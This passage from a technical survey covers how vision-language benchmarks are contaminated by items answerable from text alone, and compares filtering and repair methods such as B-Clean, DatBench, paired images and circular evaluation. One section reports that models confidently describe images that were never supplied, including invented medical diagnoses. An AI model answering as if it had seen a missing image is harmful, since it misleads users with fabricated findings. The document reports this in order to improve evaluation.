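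When the models agree, the filter can instead create new clues of the kind Gururangan and colleagues warned about. If they all answer "white" for a toilet's color, the filter removes the item with a white toilet and keeps its partner with a pink one, so an answer being the usual one becomes a clue that it is wrong.

One correct guess should therefore not be enough to remove an item with a short, common answer. Agreement among many models is better evidence if the designer compares it with how often models give that answer to similar questions. For paired items, keeping both and giving credit only when a model gets both right would be safer. The DatologyAI Team had far more items than they needed, so deleting sound ones still left them with enough, but it changed the mix of items.

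The share of items removed is also a poor guide to how much a set of questions depends on its images. Having the images raised the models' scores by 60.2 points on counting questions and 14.9 points on spatial questions, yet the filter removed 41.6% of the counting questions and only 19.0% of the spatial ones. Models can occasionally guess a small count without the image, while many of the spatial questions were too hard for them even with it.

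### Selecting items that separate models

After this filter, the DatologyAI Team looked for faulty items. When all 27 models failed an item with its image, GPT-5.2 checked the official answer against the image and could reject the item as ambiguous, mislabelled or too blurry. This step removed 42% of the spatial questions but under 1% of the general ones. The team calls the cleaned collection DatBench-Full.

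To make the smaller DatBench, they chose the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. Fitting a full item response model reliably would take results from hundreds of models, so they used the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between getting an item right (1 or 0) and a model's overall score:

r = [(M_right − M_wrong) / s] × √(p(1 − p))

M_right is the average overall score of the models that get the item right, M_wrong is the average for the others, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of models that get the item right. If p is 0.5, M_right is 70%, M_wrong is 55%, and s is 10 points, then r is 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. A negative r can point to a faulty item, as can negative discrimination in item response theory.

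On document questions, the 40% of items with the highest r accounted for about 90% of the sum of r over all items. Items that every model fails have no correlation with ability. DatBench nevertheless reserves up to a fifth of its space for such items if GPT-5.2 judged them sound, so that stronger models have room to improve.

The DatologyAI Team plotted each model's accuracy on DatBench against its accuracy on the original datasets. In the general category, scores ranged from about 65% to 80% on the original datasets and from about 10% to 65% on DatBench. As these three models show, most of the wider spread came from the selection, not from removing text-answerable items.

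| Model | Original | After filtering | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| InternVL2-2B | 63.5 | 41.7 | 12.7 |

The difference between Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-2B grew from 15.4 to 18.1 points after filtering and then to 51.0 after selection. The wide spread is unsurprising because the team chose items on which these same 27 models differed. Models outside the pool would probably differ less. The ranking also changed between steps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 8.6 points behind Qwen3-VL-8B on the original items, 2.3 ahead after filtering and 6.9 behind after selection.

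Like ordinary item response theory, this selection cannot detect text-answerable items, so it doesn't replace the text-only filter.

Scores on spatial questions often rose, because the check for faulty items had removed many that nobody could answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score, for example, went from 21.5% to 27.5%. Scores changed little on chart questions and on grounding questions, which ask the model to locate an object from a description.

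### Leaving the missing image unmentioned

The wording of a text-only test can affect how many items it identifies. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues compared two versions, mirage mode and guess mode, with GPT-5.1. In mirage mode, they left out the image and changed nothing else, so the prompt still asked for an answer based on the image. In guess mode, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason.

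Asadi and colleagues found lower accuracy in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks they tested: MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions). On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better in mirage mode in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. They suggest that the model reasons cautiously when told that the image is missing, and otherwise also uses hidden patterns in the questions. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because in guess mode the model also had to give a reason, which could have changed its answers too.

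Mirage mode is useful for filtering because it is closest to the normal test. If the model is told that the image is missing, the filter may keep items that the same model would answer from text during the actual evaluation. The prompts in this experiment also named the benchmark, which Asadi and colleagues separately found to raise accuracy, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the effect of any memorization of the dataset.

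Phantom-0 consists of the 200 questions without images described in the introduction, ten in each of 20 categories. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt. When asked to identify the tissue in a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in convincing anatomical detail. Models gave such answers more often when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, and most then did so 90% to 100% of the time.

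Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached when none was, and asked it to diagnose a skin photograph, ECG, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the model reported diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. An image that fails to upload could therefore lead to an alarming diagnosis with no warning that anything went wrong.

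The 70% to 80% of accuracy that four frontier models kept without images is an average over six benchmarks: the three above, VQA-RAD, and two video benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the high end.

A text-only filter can go out of date quickly. MMMU-Pro was filtered in 2024, but the newer models still answered nearly half the questions in its four-option version correctly without images, where guessing would give about 25%.

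| Model | With images | Without images | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 |

The newer models may know more than the four in the original pool, and they may also have trained on the questions, which have been public since 2024. On this version, with images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 points higher than GPT-4o. The newer models date from late 2025 and stronger ones have appeared since, so the best current score is probably higher.

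Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model, as in the Test-set Stress-Test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The base model predates the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It probably learned which answers tend to go with which wording, a clue that radiologists reading the X-rays would have no reason to look for.

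### B-Clean

B-Clean starts from the models that a researcher wants to compare:

1. Run every candidate model on the whole benchmark in mirage mode.
2. Remove every item that at least one of them gets right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed items, and remove whatever it gets right as well.
4. Run the candidates on the remaining items with the images.

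Asadi and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without the optional step. This removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro (leaving 428 items), 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM (leaving 514) and 77.0% of MicroVQA (leaving 240).

Three random guessers would remove 58% of a four-option benchmark, so these rates don't mean that three quarters of the items can be answered from the text alone. But the models were often right about the same questions, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. If their successes on MMMU-Pro had been unrelated, only about 15% of the items would have survived, instead of 25%. We would expect this overlap if those questions contained usable clues.

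The next table gives each model's accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, while the other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues interpret the swaps as a sign that answers given without visual evidence had partly inflated the original rankings. The swaps are weak evidence for this because, after cleaning, the two models differ by about five items on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM.

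GPT-5.1's loss of an 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more substantial, but answering from the text alone probably doesn't explain it. GPT-5.1 got 829 questions right without images, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 858. GPT-5.1's lead came from the removed items, where it got about 79% right with images, compared with 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If questions answerable without images had inflated the scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have gained at least as much as GPT-5.1.

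The low scores on MicroVQA, such as 15% or 23%, may reflect some real use of the microscope images, even though they are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Every remaining item is one that each model had answered wrongly without the image, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score 0%. Some of the correct answers may also be fresh guesses, and repeating the runs would help to distinguish these from real use of the images.

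The filter removes items that any of the compared models can answer without the image, so the scores apply only to that comparison. A model outside the pool would have an advantage because the items that it alone could answer from text would remain. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating the scores as absolute or comparing them with those of other models. Adding a fourth model requires filtering again, which can only make the benchmark smaller.

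### Keeping items on which the video helps

A filter can also consider how much the visual input helps, instead of deleting every item that models can answer from text. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) develops such a filter for multiple-choice questions about traffic accident videos.

They first tested four benchmarks with four vision-language models. On MM-AU, average accuracy was 53.3% without the video and 48.6% with it. Giving one model more frames made it worse, so a lack of visual detail doesn't explain the result. On SUTD-TrafficQA, by contrast, the video raised average accuracy from 30.9% to 42.7%.

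Their measure for a single item is:

Shortcut Score = text evidence − visual benefit

The text evidence is an average over text-only models. A model contributes 0 if its answer is wrong and its confidence if its answer is right. Confidence runs from 0, when the model assigns every option the same probability, to 1, when it assigns all the probability to one option. The visual benefit is the average amount by which the video raises the probability that vision-language models assign to the correct answer, divided by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of options. The filter keeps items with a score of 0.1 or less.

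Suppose that two of three text-only models answer a five-option question correctly, each with a confidence of 0.6. The text evidence is 1.2 / 3, or 0.4. If the video raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.16, the visual benefit is 0.16 / 0.8, or 0.2. The score is then 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2, and the filter removes the item. If the video raises the probability by 0.32, the visual benefit is 0.4 and the score is zero, so the filter keeps the item even though two models could answer it from text.

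Korkut and colleagues compared this filter with MMStar's approach and B-Clean by testing LLaVA-OneVision, which was not used in the filtering. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, with each gap recalculated as accuracy with the video minus accuracy without it.

| Benchmark | Filter | Items left | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | None | 2,453 | 45.5 | 45.7 | −0.2 |
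| MM-AU | As in MMStar | 1,252 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 0.3 |
| MM-AU | B-Clean | 701 | 23.5 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| MM-AU | Shortcut Score | 836 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 7.4 |
| VRU-Accident | None | 6,000 | 63.0 | 50.1 | 12.9 |
| VRU-Accident | As in MMStar | 3,926 | 52.8 | 37.2 | 15.6 |
| VRU-Accident | B-Clean | 2,709 | 52.4 | 21.8 | 30.6 |
| VRU-Accident | Shortcut Score | 4,088 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 25.5 |

The paper gives very different gaps for B-Clean, −19.9 points on MM-AU and −10.7 on VRU-Accident, and concludes that B-Clean removes visually useful questions. Those numbers don't match the paper's formula. The −10.7 equals the accuracy with video after B-Clean minus the accuracy with video on the full benchmark, so it seems to be a calculation error. Applying the formula consistently gives B-Clean the widest gap on both benchmarks.

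That doesn't make B-Clean the better filter, because it left fewer items and part of its gap comes from pushing the text-only score below chance (20% on MM-AU and 25% on VRU-Accident). On MM-AU, LLaVA-OneVision scored only 3.5 points above chance with the video after B-Clean. The Shortcut Score left more items that a model could answer correctly, but also more that it could answer from text alone. After that filter, the text-only score on VRU-Accident was still nearly 19 points above chance.

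Filtering by the Shortcut Score can also remove good items. If the video misleads the models, the visual benefit is negative and the score rises, even when no model can answer from the text. The filter could therefore remove a difficult visual question that current models misread.

Repeated answer wording caused some of MM-AU's problems. One phrase was the correct answer in 234 items, and text-only models also picked a similar phrase in an item where it was wrong.

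### When one image is enough

Text-only tests miss a related fault in multi-image benchmarks. Each item should require a model to combine the images or find the relevant one, but a single image may already contain the answer. The model fails when all the images are removed, so the item appears sound.

*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked 32,688 multi-image items from 19 public benchmarks. Its first filter removed 545 items that four models all answered correctly from just one of the images, whatever the order of the options. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol then separately examined each remaining item. Each model answered from the text alone, answered again with all the images, named any single image that was enough, and gave a verdict. A person settled disagreements.

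Altogether, 32.8% of the items did not test multi-image reasoning as posed:

| Problem | Share of items |
|---|---|
| One image is enough | 21.2% |
| The question alone is enough | 3.0% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 6.0% |
| Wrong label or scoring | 2.1% |
| Duplicate | 0.5% |

A text-only filter, which targets the items in the second row, would have missed the much larger group in the first row. The problem was worst in MaRVL, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true. One image or the text alone was enough to answer 55.8% of its items.

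To check the verdicts, Cho and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of seeing all the images a model gets from just one:

recovery ratio = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

They hid images by turning them grey and averaged one-image accuracy over every choice of visible image. Across 23 open-weight models, the median ratio was 0.78 on items the audit had removed because one image or the text alone was enough to answer them, and 0.18 on items it had kept. The ratio was still much higher on removed items than on kept ones when unrelated images replaced the grey ones. This is good evidence for the audit's verdicts as a group, but individual verdicts are less certain because two human reviewers agreed with the audit on only 82.6% of their answers in a sample of 1,000 items, about as often as they agreed with each other.

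Models can fail to combine images even when an item is sound. For three of the models, 75% to 85% of the wrong choices on the kept items matched an answer the same model gave from one image. A random wrong option would match 46% to 53% of the time.

The resulting benchmark has about 18,700 items, including 1,406 that Cho and colleagues rewrote. They verified 400 of the hardest items by hand, and the best proprietary model scored 68% on these.

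### Filtering with captions and model judges

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan et al., 2026) removed items that a model could answer from a description of the image. One model received the image and question and was instructed to write a detailed caption without answering the question. Another model then answered five times from the question and caption, and the item was removed if at least three answers were correct. People checked the rest, and the final benchmark has 1,200 items.

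This filter also removes items that depend on the image, because a caption can supply the visual information, as it did on CountBench. The strict rule suits Yan and colleagues' study of whether models benefit from adding drawings or marks to an image as they reason, because problems that a caption can solve rarely need them. But it would discard many good questions from a benchmark of ordinary image understanding.

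In *MEMLENS*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about long conversations that contain images. The questions leave out the name of an object shown in an image, using "the bridge shown", for instance, instead of "the Golden Gate Bridge". A rule-based check dropped questions whose answer was still clear from the text of the conversation. GPT-5.1 then received only the question and removed any that could be answered from general knowledge. After three rounds of human review, 789 of about 20,000 candidates remained.

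About a fifth of these questions are deliberately answerable without an image. On the other 634, GPT-5.4 scored 93.1% with the relevant text and images and 1.7% with only the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 89.4% to 1.9%. These drops are strong evidence that the models needed the images. Refusals may account for some of the difference, because both models scored exactly 0% without images on questions that combine several conversations. Some of those questions ask for a count, so a model that always guessed should occasionally have been right.

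## Rewriting items instead of removing them

Removing items works when a benchmark has many of them, but a small benchmark can lose whole topics. B-Clean left only 240 items of MicroVQA, and the hand-written filters for VSI-Bench left 54 medium-difficulty questions about relative direction. *NaturalBench* (2024) reports that balancing the answers in GQA, the set of questions about everyday photographs, meant discarding over 90% of the questions collected. Rewriting items keeps the topics, and it also makes sense when only the answer options are faulty.

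Repairs have their own risk, because each of the methods below can introduce a new shortcut.

### Giving each question two images

The image pairs in VQA v2 were an early large-scale repair of biased items. To create the pairs, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original. The workers picked an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question about the new image.

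Suppose a question's correct answer is "yes" for one image and "no" for the other. A model that ignores the image receives the same input both times. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it gets at most one of the two right, so it scores zero when credit requires both. If it instead guesses independently each time, answering "yes" with probability p, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

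*Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) used this stricter scoring on pairs of altered scenes. A baseline that always gave the most common answer was right on about half of the individual questions but never got both answers in a pair right.

The usual VQA v2 score averages over single items, so a model can still get a substantial score by answering from the text alone. A text-only network trained separately on each dataset scored 48.21% on the original and 43.01% on VQA v2. One model that also received the images scored over 50% on single items, but answered correctly for both images in only 17.7% of the pairs.

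Pairing also failed for some of the questions with the strongest priors. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, including "What color is the banana?", because every banana in the similar photographs was yellow. For about another 9%, the two images had the same most common answer.

The second image can introduce a new clue to the answer. People wrote each question while looking at the first image, and other people later matched it to the second. A model could learn to recognise when a question fits an image less naturally and use that to guess the correct answer.

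### Changing the answers between training and test

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) created the VQA-CP dataset by redividing existing images and questions between training and test. It grouped items by the question's opening words and its answer, such as "What color is the" and "white", and put each group entirely in training or test. A model that had learned to answer "white" in training would then be wrong on the test questions.

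The text-only network's accuracy fell from 43.01% on VQA v2 to 15.95% on the corresponding version of VQA-CP, and the 2016 VQA Challenge winner's accuracy fell from 59.71% to 36.33%. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022), the accuracy of newer models with much more training on images and text still dropped by at least 22%.

But the new division created its own pattern. If all the "yes" items for one kind of question are in the training set, only "no" items remain for the test. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that used only a question's opening words and favoured answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any published method in their comparison. CSS, whose yes/no score hardly changed with swapped images, had scored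 almost the same.

Teney and colleagues recommend also testing each model on 8,000 items held out from the training set, where the answers follow the training pattern. When they made an ordinary model avoid its first choice of answer, its yes/no accuracy rose from 42.98% to 82.44% on the test set but fell from 79.45% to 44.12% on the held-out items. In many earlier papers, researchers missed this trade-off because they retrained their models on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced, before checking ordinary performance.

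### Crossing two images with two questions

*NaturalBench* pairs the questions as well as the images. Each group contains four items with this pattern of answers:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | Yes | No |
| **Question 2** | No | Yes |

A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to a question for both images, and one that ignores the question gives the same answer to both questions about an image. Neither can get all four answers right unless it varies its guesses at random. Group scoring gives credit only when all four are right, so random guessing succeeds (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of the time.

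The researchers chose similar photographs whose captions confused CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that match images with text. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and the researchers kept an item only if two people agreed on its answer. Some questions have two options other than "yes" and "no", but the answers alternate in the same way.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the text and answers of half the benchmark. The model did no better than chance on the other half under group scoring. The same kind of training raised its score well above chance on several earlier benchmarks. In MMStar, "yes" was correct three times as often as "no", even though the benchmark had passed a text-only filter.

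The table gives results in percent. Every question has two possible answers, so a model that gets exactly one image right has given the same answer for both images. The last column is therefore twice the difference between the first two.

| | Single items | Both images right | All four right | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 25 |
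| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 | 34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 | 59 |
| BLIP-2 (3B language model) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 2.1 | 84 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 50 |

A low group score isn't necessarily a sign of language priors, since one wrong answer makes the whole group count as wrong. If o3's errors were independent, it would get all four answers right 55% of the time (0.861⁴), which matches its actual score. It would also repeat its answer for 24% of the pairs, close to the actual 25%. BLIP-2, an older model, would repeat its answer for 49% of the pairs if its errors were independent, but it did so for 84%, so it clearly tended to give the same answer whatever the image showed. The newest model in the table dates from 2025, so the table doesn't show how well current models do.

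Pairing images with different correct answers creates a new shortcut for a model that knows about the pairing. GPT-4o got both answers right for 65.0% of the pairs, but for 94.0% when its decision threshold was adjusted so that it had to give different answers to the two images. Part of the gain comes from easier guessing, because random guesses are both right half the time if the answers must differ, instead of a quarter of the time. Testing each item separately prevents a model from comparing its answers within a group.

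The multiple-choice questions may have a second weakness. When the two questions about an image have different options, a model might choose the option that matches the image without reading the question. Image-only tests showed models doing this on several newer benchmarks. Yes/no questions avoid the problem because their options give no clue about the question.

### Removing the answer options

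If the options give away the answer, the simplest repair is to remove the options. For DatBench, the DatologyAI Team did this wherever they could, and used the language model Qwen3-30B to judge whether each free-form answer meant the same as the official one. Removing the options lowered the AI2D score from 77.56% to 40.53%, the 37-point drop described in the introduction.

Chance-adjusted accuracy helps to estimate how much of that loss came from guessing. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, use it to compare benchmarks with different numbers of options:

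chance-adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Correcting for random guessing among four options lowers AI2D's 77.56% to (77.56 − 25) / 75, or 70.1%. If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, lucky guesses added about 7.5 points. The other 30 points of the drop must have other causes. Naming an answer is harder than picking one, the models could no longer rule out implausible options, and the judge may have rejected some correct answers.

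Neither figure measures the loss due to language priors. Removing the options eliminates clues in their wording, but a model can still answer "four" to the mosquito question without the diagram. Even after the conversion, nearly all of the 27 models answered some AI2D questions from the text alone. To measure the effect on priors, a designer needs to run both formats without images and compare the scores, adjusting the multiple-choice score for chance.

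Converting multiple-choice questions to an open-ended format can make guessing from priors harder to notice, because open-ended questions have no obvious chance level. A lenient judge may accept vague answers that fit almost any image. If a question is unclear without its options, the designer has to add a hint about the expected answer, and the hint may reveal that answer.

Some questions can't be converted. In LogicVista, the options are pictures that might come next in a sequence. Many MMBench questions make sense only with their options, and some questions in MME-RealWorld, a set of high-resolution images, involve so many objects that an exact count would be unreasonable. The DatologyAI Team used circular evaluation for questions like these.

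### Rotating the answer options

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced circular evaluation, which repeats each item with its answer options rotated. Kołos and colleagues later used this method on PoVisLE. A model earns credit for an item only if it answers correctly in every rotation. Testing can stop at the first mistake, so it usually takes less computation than one full run per option.

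Circular evaluation removes the advantage of favouring one position. A model that always chooses A would get about a quarter of four-option questions right in a single run, but none under circular evaluation. OpenFlamingo v2's score on MMBench's development set fell from 36.7% in a single run to 2.6% under circular evaluation. Adding options, as in MMMU-Pro, also makes guessing less successful, but a model can still earn credit for a single lucky guess.

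Circular evaluation removes most lucky guesses but does not correct for language priors. Suppose a model answers 40% of four-option items from the image and another 20% from the text, and guesses at random on the remaining 40%. In a single run, it scores 40 + 20 + 10 = 70%. Under circular evaluation, random guessing gets all four rotations right only 0.4% of the time, so the score falls to about 60%. This removes the 10 points from guessing but not the 20 from the text. A model that can answer a question about mosquito development without the image will choose "four" in whichever position it appears.

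Running the rotations without images would reveal those 20 points, but a high score can have another cause. A model may consistently prefer one option, such as the longest. If that preference is unrelated to the correct answer, the model will still be right in every rotation on a quarter of four-option items. A text-only circular score of 10% is therefore far above what guessing at random in each rotation would produce, but it doesn't prove that the text contains a useful clue. To support that conclusion, the text-only score from a single run should also be above 25%.

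The new risk is that circular evaluation rewards consistency, whether or not it comes from the image. It also penalises models that are usually right. With seven options, a model with an independent 90% chance of success on each run passes only 48% of the time. For questions with more than four options, *MangaUB* (2024) therefore adds a score based on the model's most frequent answer across the rotations. Cai and colleagues found that single runs ranked models in broadly the same order as circular evaluation, so the extra runs may be unnecessary if only the ranking matters.

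### Replacing options written by a model

Developers increasingly use language models to write the wrong answers for multiple-choice questions, and the writing style can reveal which answers are wrong. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, using ten-second overhead videos of traffic. Each question asks what a particular road user did, such as changing lanes or reversing. Gemini 2.5 turned the recorded label into a sentence for the correct answer, then wrote three wrong options.

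A text-only test revealed only part of the problem. Without the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 29.6%, where chance was 25%. But when Kulgod and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B on these questions with the videos, it learned to recognise the correct option from its text. It scored 91.9% on new questions without the videos, compared with 88.7% for human experts on a sample of the full test set.

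Their repair takes the wrong options from other items:

1. Choose three labels that differ from the item's correct label.
2. For each one, take the correct answer from another item with that label.
3. Change the road user named in that answer to match the question.

The same sentences now appear as right answers in some items and wrong answers in others, so style no longer indicates whether an answer is right. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on each version.

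| Test | Original options | Borrowed options |
|---|---|---|
| With video, one run | 93.8 | 75.7 |
| With video, right in all four option orders | 89.0 | 66.4 |
| Without video | 91.9 | 27.9 |

Rewriting the items cut text-only accuracy from 66.9 points above chance to 2.9. Circular evaluation would not have exposed the original fault, since the model still scored 89.0% when it had to answer correctly for every order of the options.

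Accuracy with the videos also fell, but the questions were still answerable with the borrowed options. Accuracy with the videos rose to 92.1% when Kulgod and colleagues also trained the image encoder and left the options out of many early training examples. This version scored 29.9% without the videos.

The text-only figures in the table exclude questions that offer "agent not visible" as an option. A model trained to use the video sensibly chooses that option when the video is blank, so including those questions would complicate the result. The option may also provide a new clue, because it is the correct answer for 18.8% of items, while each of the 12 other labels is correct for only 6% to 8%. If the wrong labels are drawn with equal probability, "agent not visible" is a wrong option in about 20% of items, so it is correct in nearly half of the questions that offer it, instead of a quarter.

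Uneven label frequencies could also explain much of the remaining 2.9 points. Under the same assumption, always choosing the most common label among the four options would score about 27% on the questions in the table. Drawing the wrong options in proportion to how often each label is the correct answer would remove most of this advantage.

Borrowed options can also be too easy to reject. Gemini could include only what the label contained, so these answers had few details that might clash with another video. In a benchmark with more detailed answers, a borrowed option might mention a red van when the video shows none. A model could then use the video to eliminate that option without reading the question, and the repair would replace a text bias with an image bias.

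## Checking that a cleaned benchmark is better than the original

Models usually score lower on a cleaned benchmark than on the original, especially without the images. A filter can lower scores just by keeping the items that particular models got wrong, so the drop doesn't show that the remaining items are better.

### How a filter can create a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with four options each. The text alone is enough to answer 200 of them, and the other 800 need the image. Models A and B both answer the 200 correctly from the text. Each model identifies the relevant visual detail in 400 of the 800 and answers those correctly. On the other 400 it relies on its language prior, which gives the right answer for 25% of those items. Both models therefore score 200 + 400 + 100 = 700, or 70%.

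The designer runs A once without the images and removes every item it gets right. This removes the 200 text-answerable items, but also 200 of the 800 items that need the image, because A's prior happens to be right on a quarter of them. A perceives 300 of the 600 remaining items. On the other 300, it falls back on the same prior, which is now always wrong, so A scores 50%. B also perceives 300, but its prior is unrelated to A's and is still right on 75 of the rest, so B scores 62.5%. The two models perceive images equally well, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of filter pool, the set of models whose text-only answers decide which items to remove.

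The table compares this filter with random removal and with a perfect filter. Scores are in percent.

| Items removed | Items left | A with images | A without | B with images | B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| 400 at random | 600 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| The 400 that A got right without images | 600 | 50 | 0 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Only the 200 text-answerable ones | 800 | 62.5 | 25 | 62.5 | 25 |

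A perfect filter would widen the vision-blind gap from 30 to 37.5 points for both models. The real filter also widens B's gap to 37.5 points, but it widens A's to 50, so a designer who measured the improvement on A would greatly overstate it.

The example assumes that A repeats its text-only guess whenever it can't interpret the image. If it made a fresh guess each time, it would score 62.5%, the same as B. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

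Filtering with both models in the pool restores the tie. It leaves 450 items, and both models score 50% on them, which is the share they can answer from the image. This supports B-Clean's rule of filtering with every model under comparison. A third model with the same visual accuracy but an unrelated language prior would still score 62.5% on those items.

### Evidence from text benchmarks

Researchers have measured this effect mainly on benchmarks without images. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted AFLite to filter only test items and repeated the filtering with 18 language models on four datasets. They ranked all 18 models on each filtered set. On the sets filtered using a given pretrained model, that model fell several places unless it was already among the weakest, and it never rose. The order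 of the other models also depended on which model was used for filtering.

Some of this instability may be noise. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with three labels, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and a few items were enough to change the models' ranking.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that a model's own vote can't raise its score if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. Replacing a member of the pool with an outside model affects only items that are one vote away from removal and on which the two models disagree. With the member in the pool, the items it got wrong stay, while those it got right are removed but would have stayed if the outside model had voted instead. Taking part can therefore only lower the member's score or leave it unchanged.

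For a text-only filter, the proof applies to text-only scores. Scores with images come from new answers, so a model in the filtering pool is at a disadvantage on them only if it tends to repeat its text-only mistakes. Li measured a comparable case on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with two prompt formats. In pools of eight models, being in the pool lowered a model's score by 4.05 points in the format used for filtering and 1.24 points in the other. The loss shrank as pools grew, to 0.39 points in the filtering format with 96 models.

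Models related to a pool member can also score lower. When four of the eight models in the pool came from one family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to comparable models, than when the family had only one vote.

Li also examined the questions from MMLU, a text-only set of exam questions, that were kept in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Eight models helped filter the questions, and people then reviewed them. Of 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 changed order between the full set and the kept questions, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets with the same number of questions in each subject. Most of the 261 changes involved systems that scored close to chance on the kept questions. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as with random subsets. When Li added systems derived from the filter models, 36 reversals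 were too large to be sampling noise. In all 36, the system that fell behind was derived from Llama-2, the family that included four of the eight filter models.

### The cost of a large pool

If M models each guess independently among four options, the chance that they are all wrong is 0.75^M. With three models, removing every item that at least one model answers correctly therefore keeps 42% of the items that need the image. With eight models it keeps 10%, and with 27 it keeps 0.04%. In the worked example, this would leave 338 of the 800 items with three models, 80 with eight and most likely none with 27.

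The removal rule harms the benchmark more than the size of the pool does. The next table shows the share of items that different rules remove if the models answer independently. The last column is for items whose text gives each model a 70% chance of being right.

| Pool | Removal rule | Items needing the image | Items with a strong text clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 models | Any model is right | 90% | Over 99% |
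| 8 models | At least 3 are right | 32% | 99% |
| 8 models | At least 6 are right | 0.4% | 55% |
| 27 models | Any model is right | 99.96% | Over 99% |
| 27 models | At least 14 are right | 0.2% | 99% |

With eight models, a strict rule misses nearly half of the clues, and a lenient one discards many good items. With 27 models, a simple majority rule largely avoids both problems.

Repeated tries have the same problem as extra models. If a model makes ten independent guesses on each four-option question and one correct guess is enough to remove it, the filter discards 94% of the questions that need the image. *CaptionQA* (2025), a benchmark of how useful captions are, instead removes a question if a language model's accuracy over ten tries, with the options shuffled each time, is slightly above chance. With four options, requiring at least three correct answers out of ten would still remove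 47% of the questions that need the image, and requiring at least four would remove 22%.

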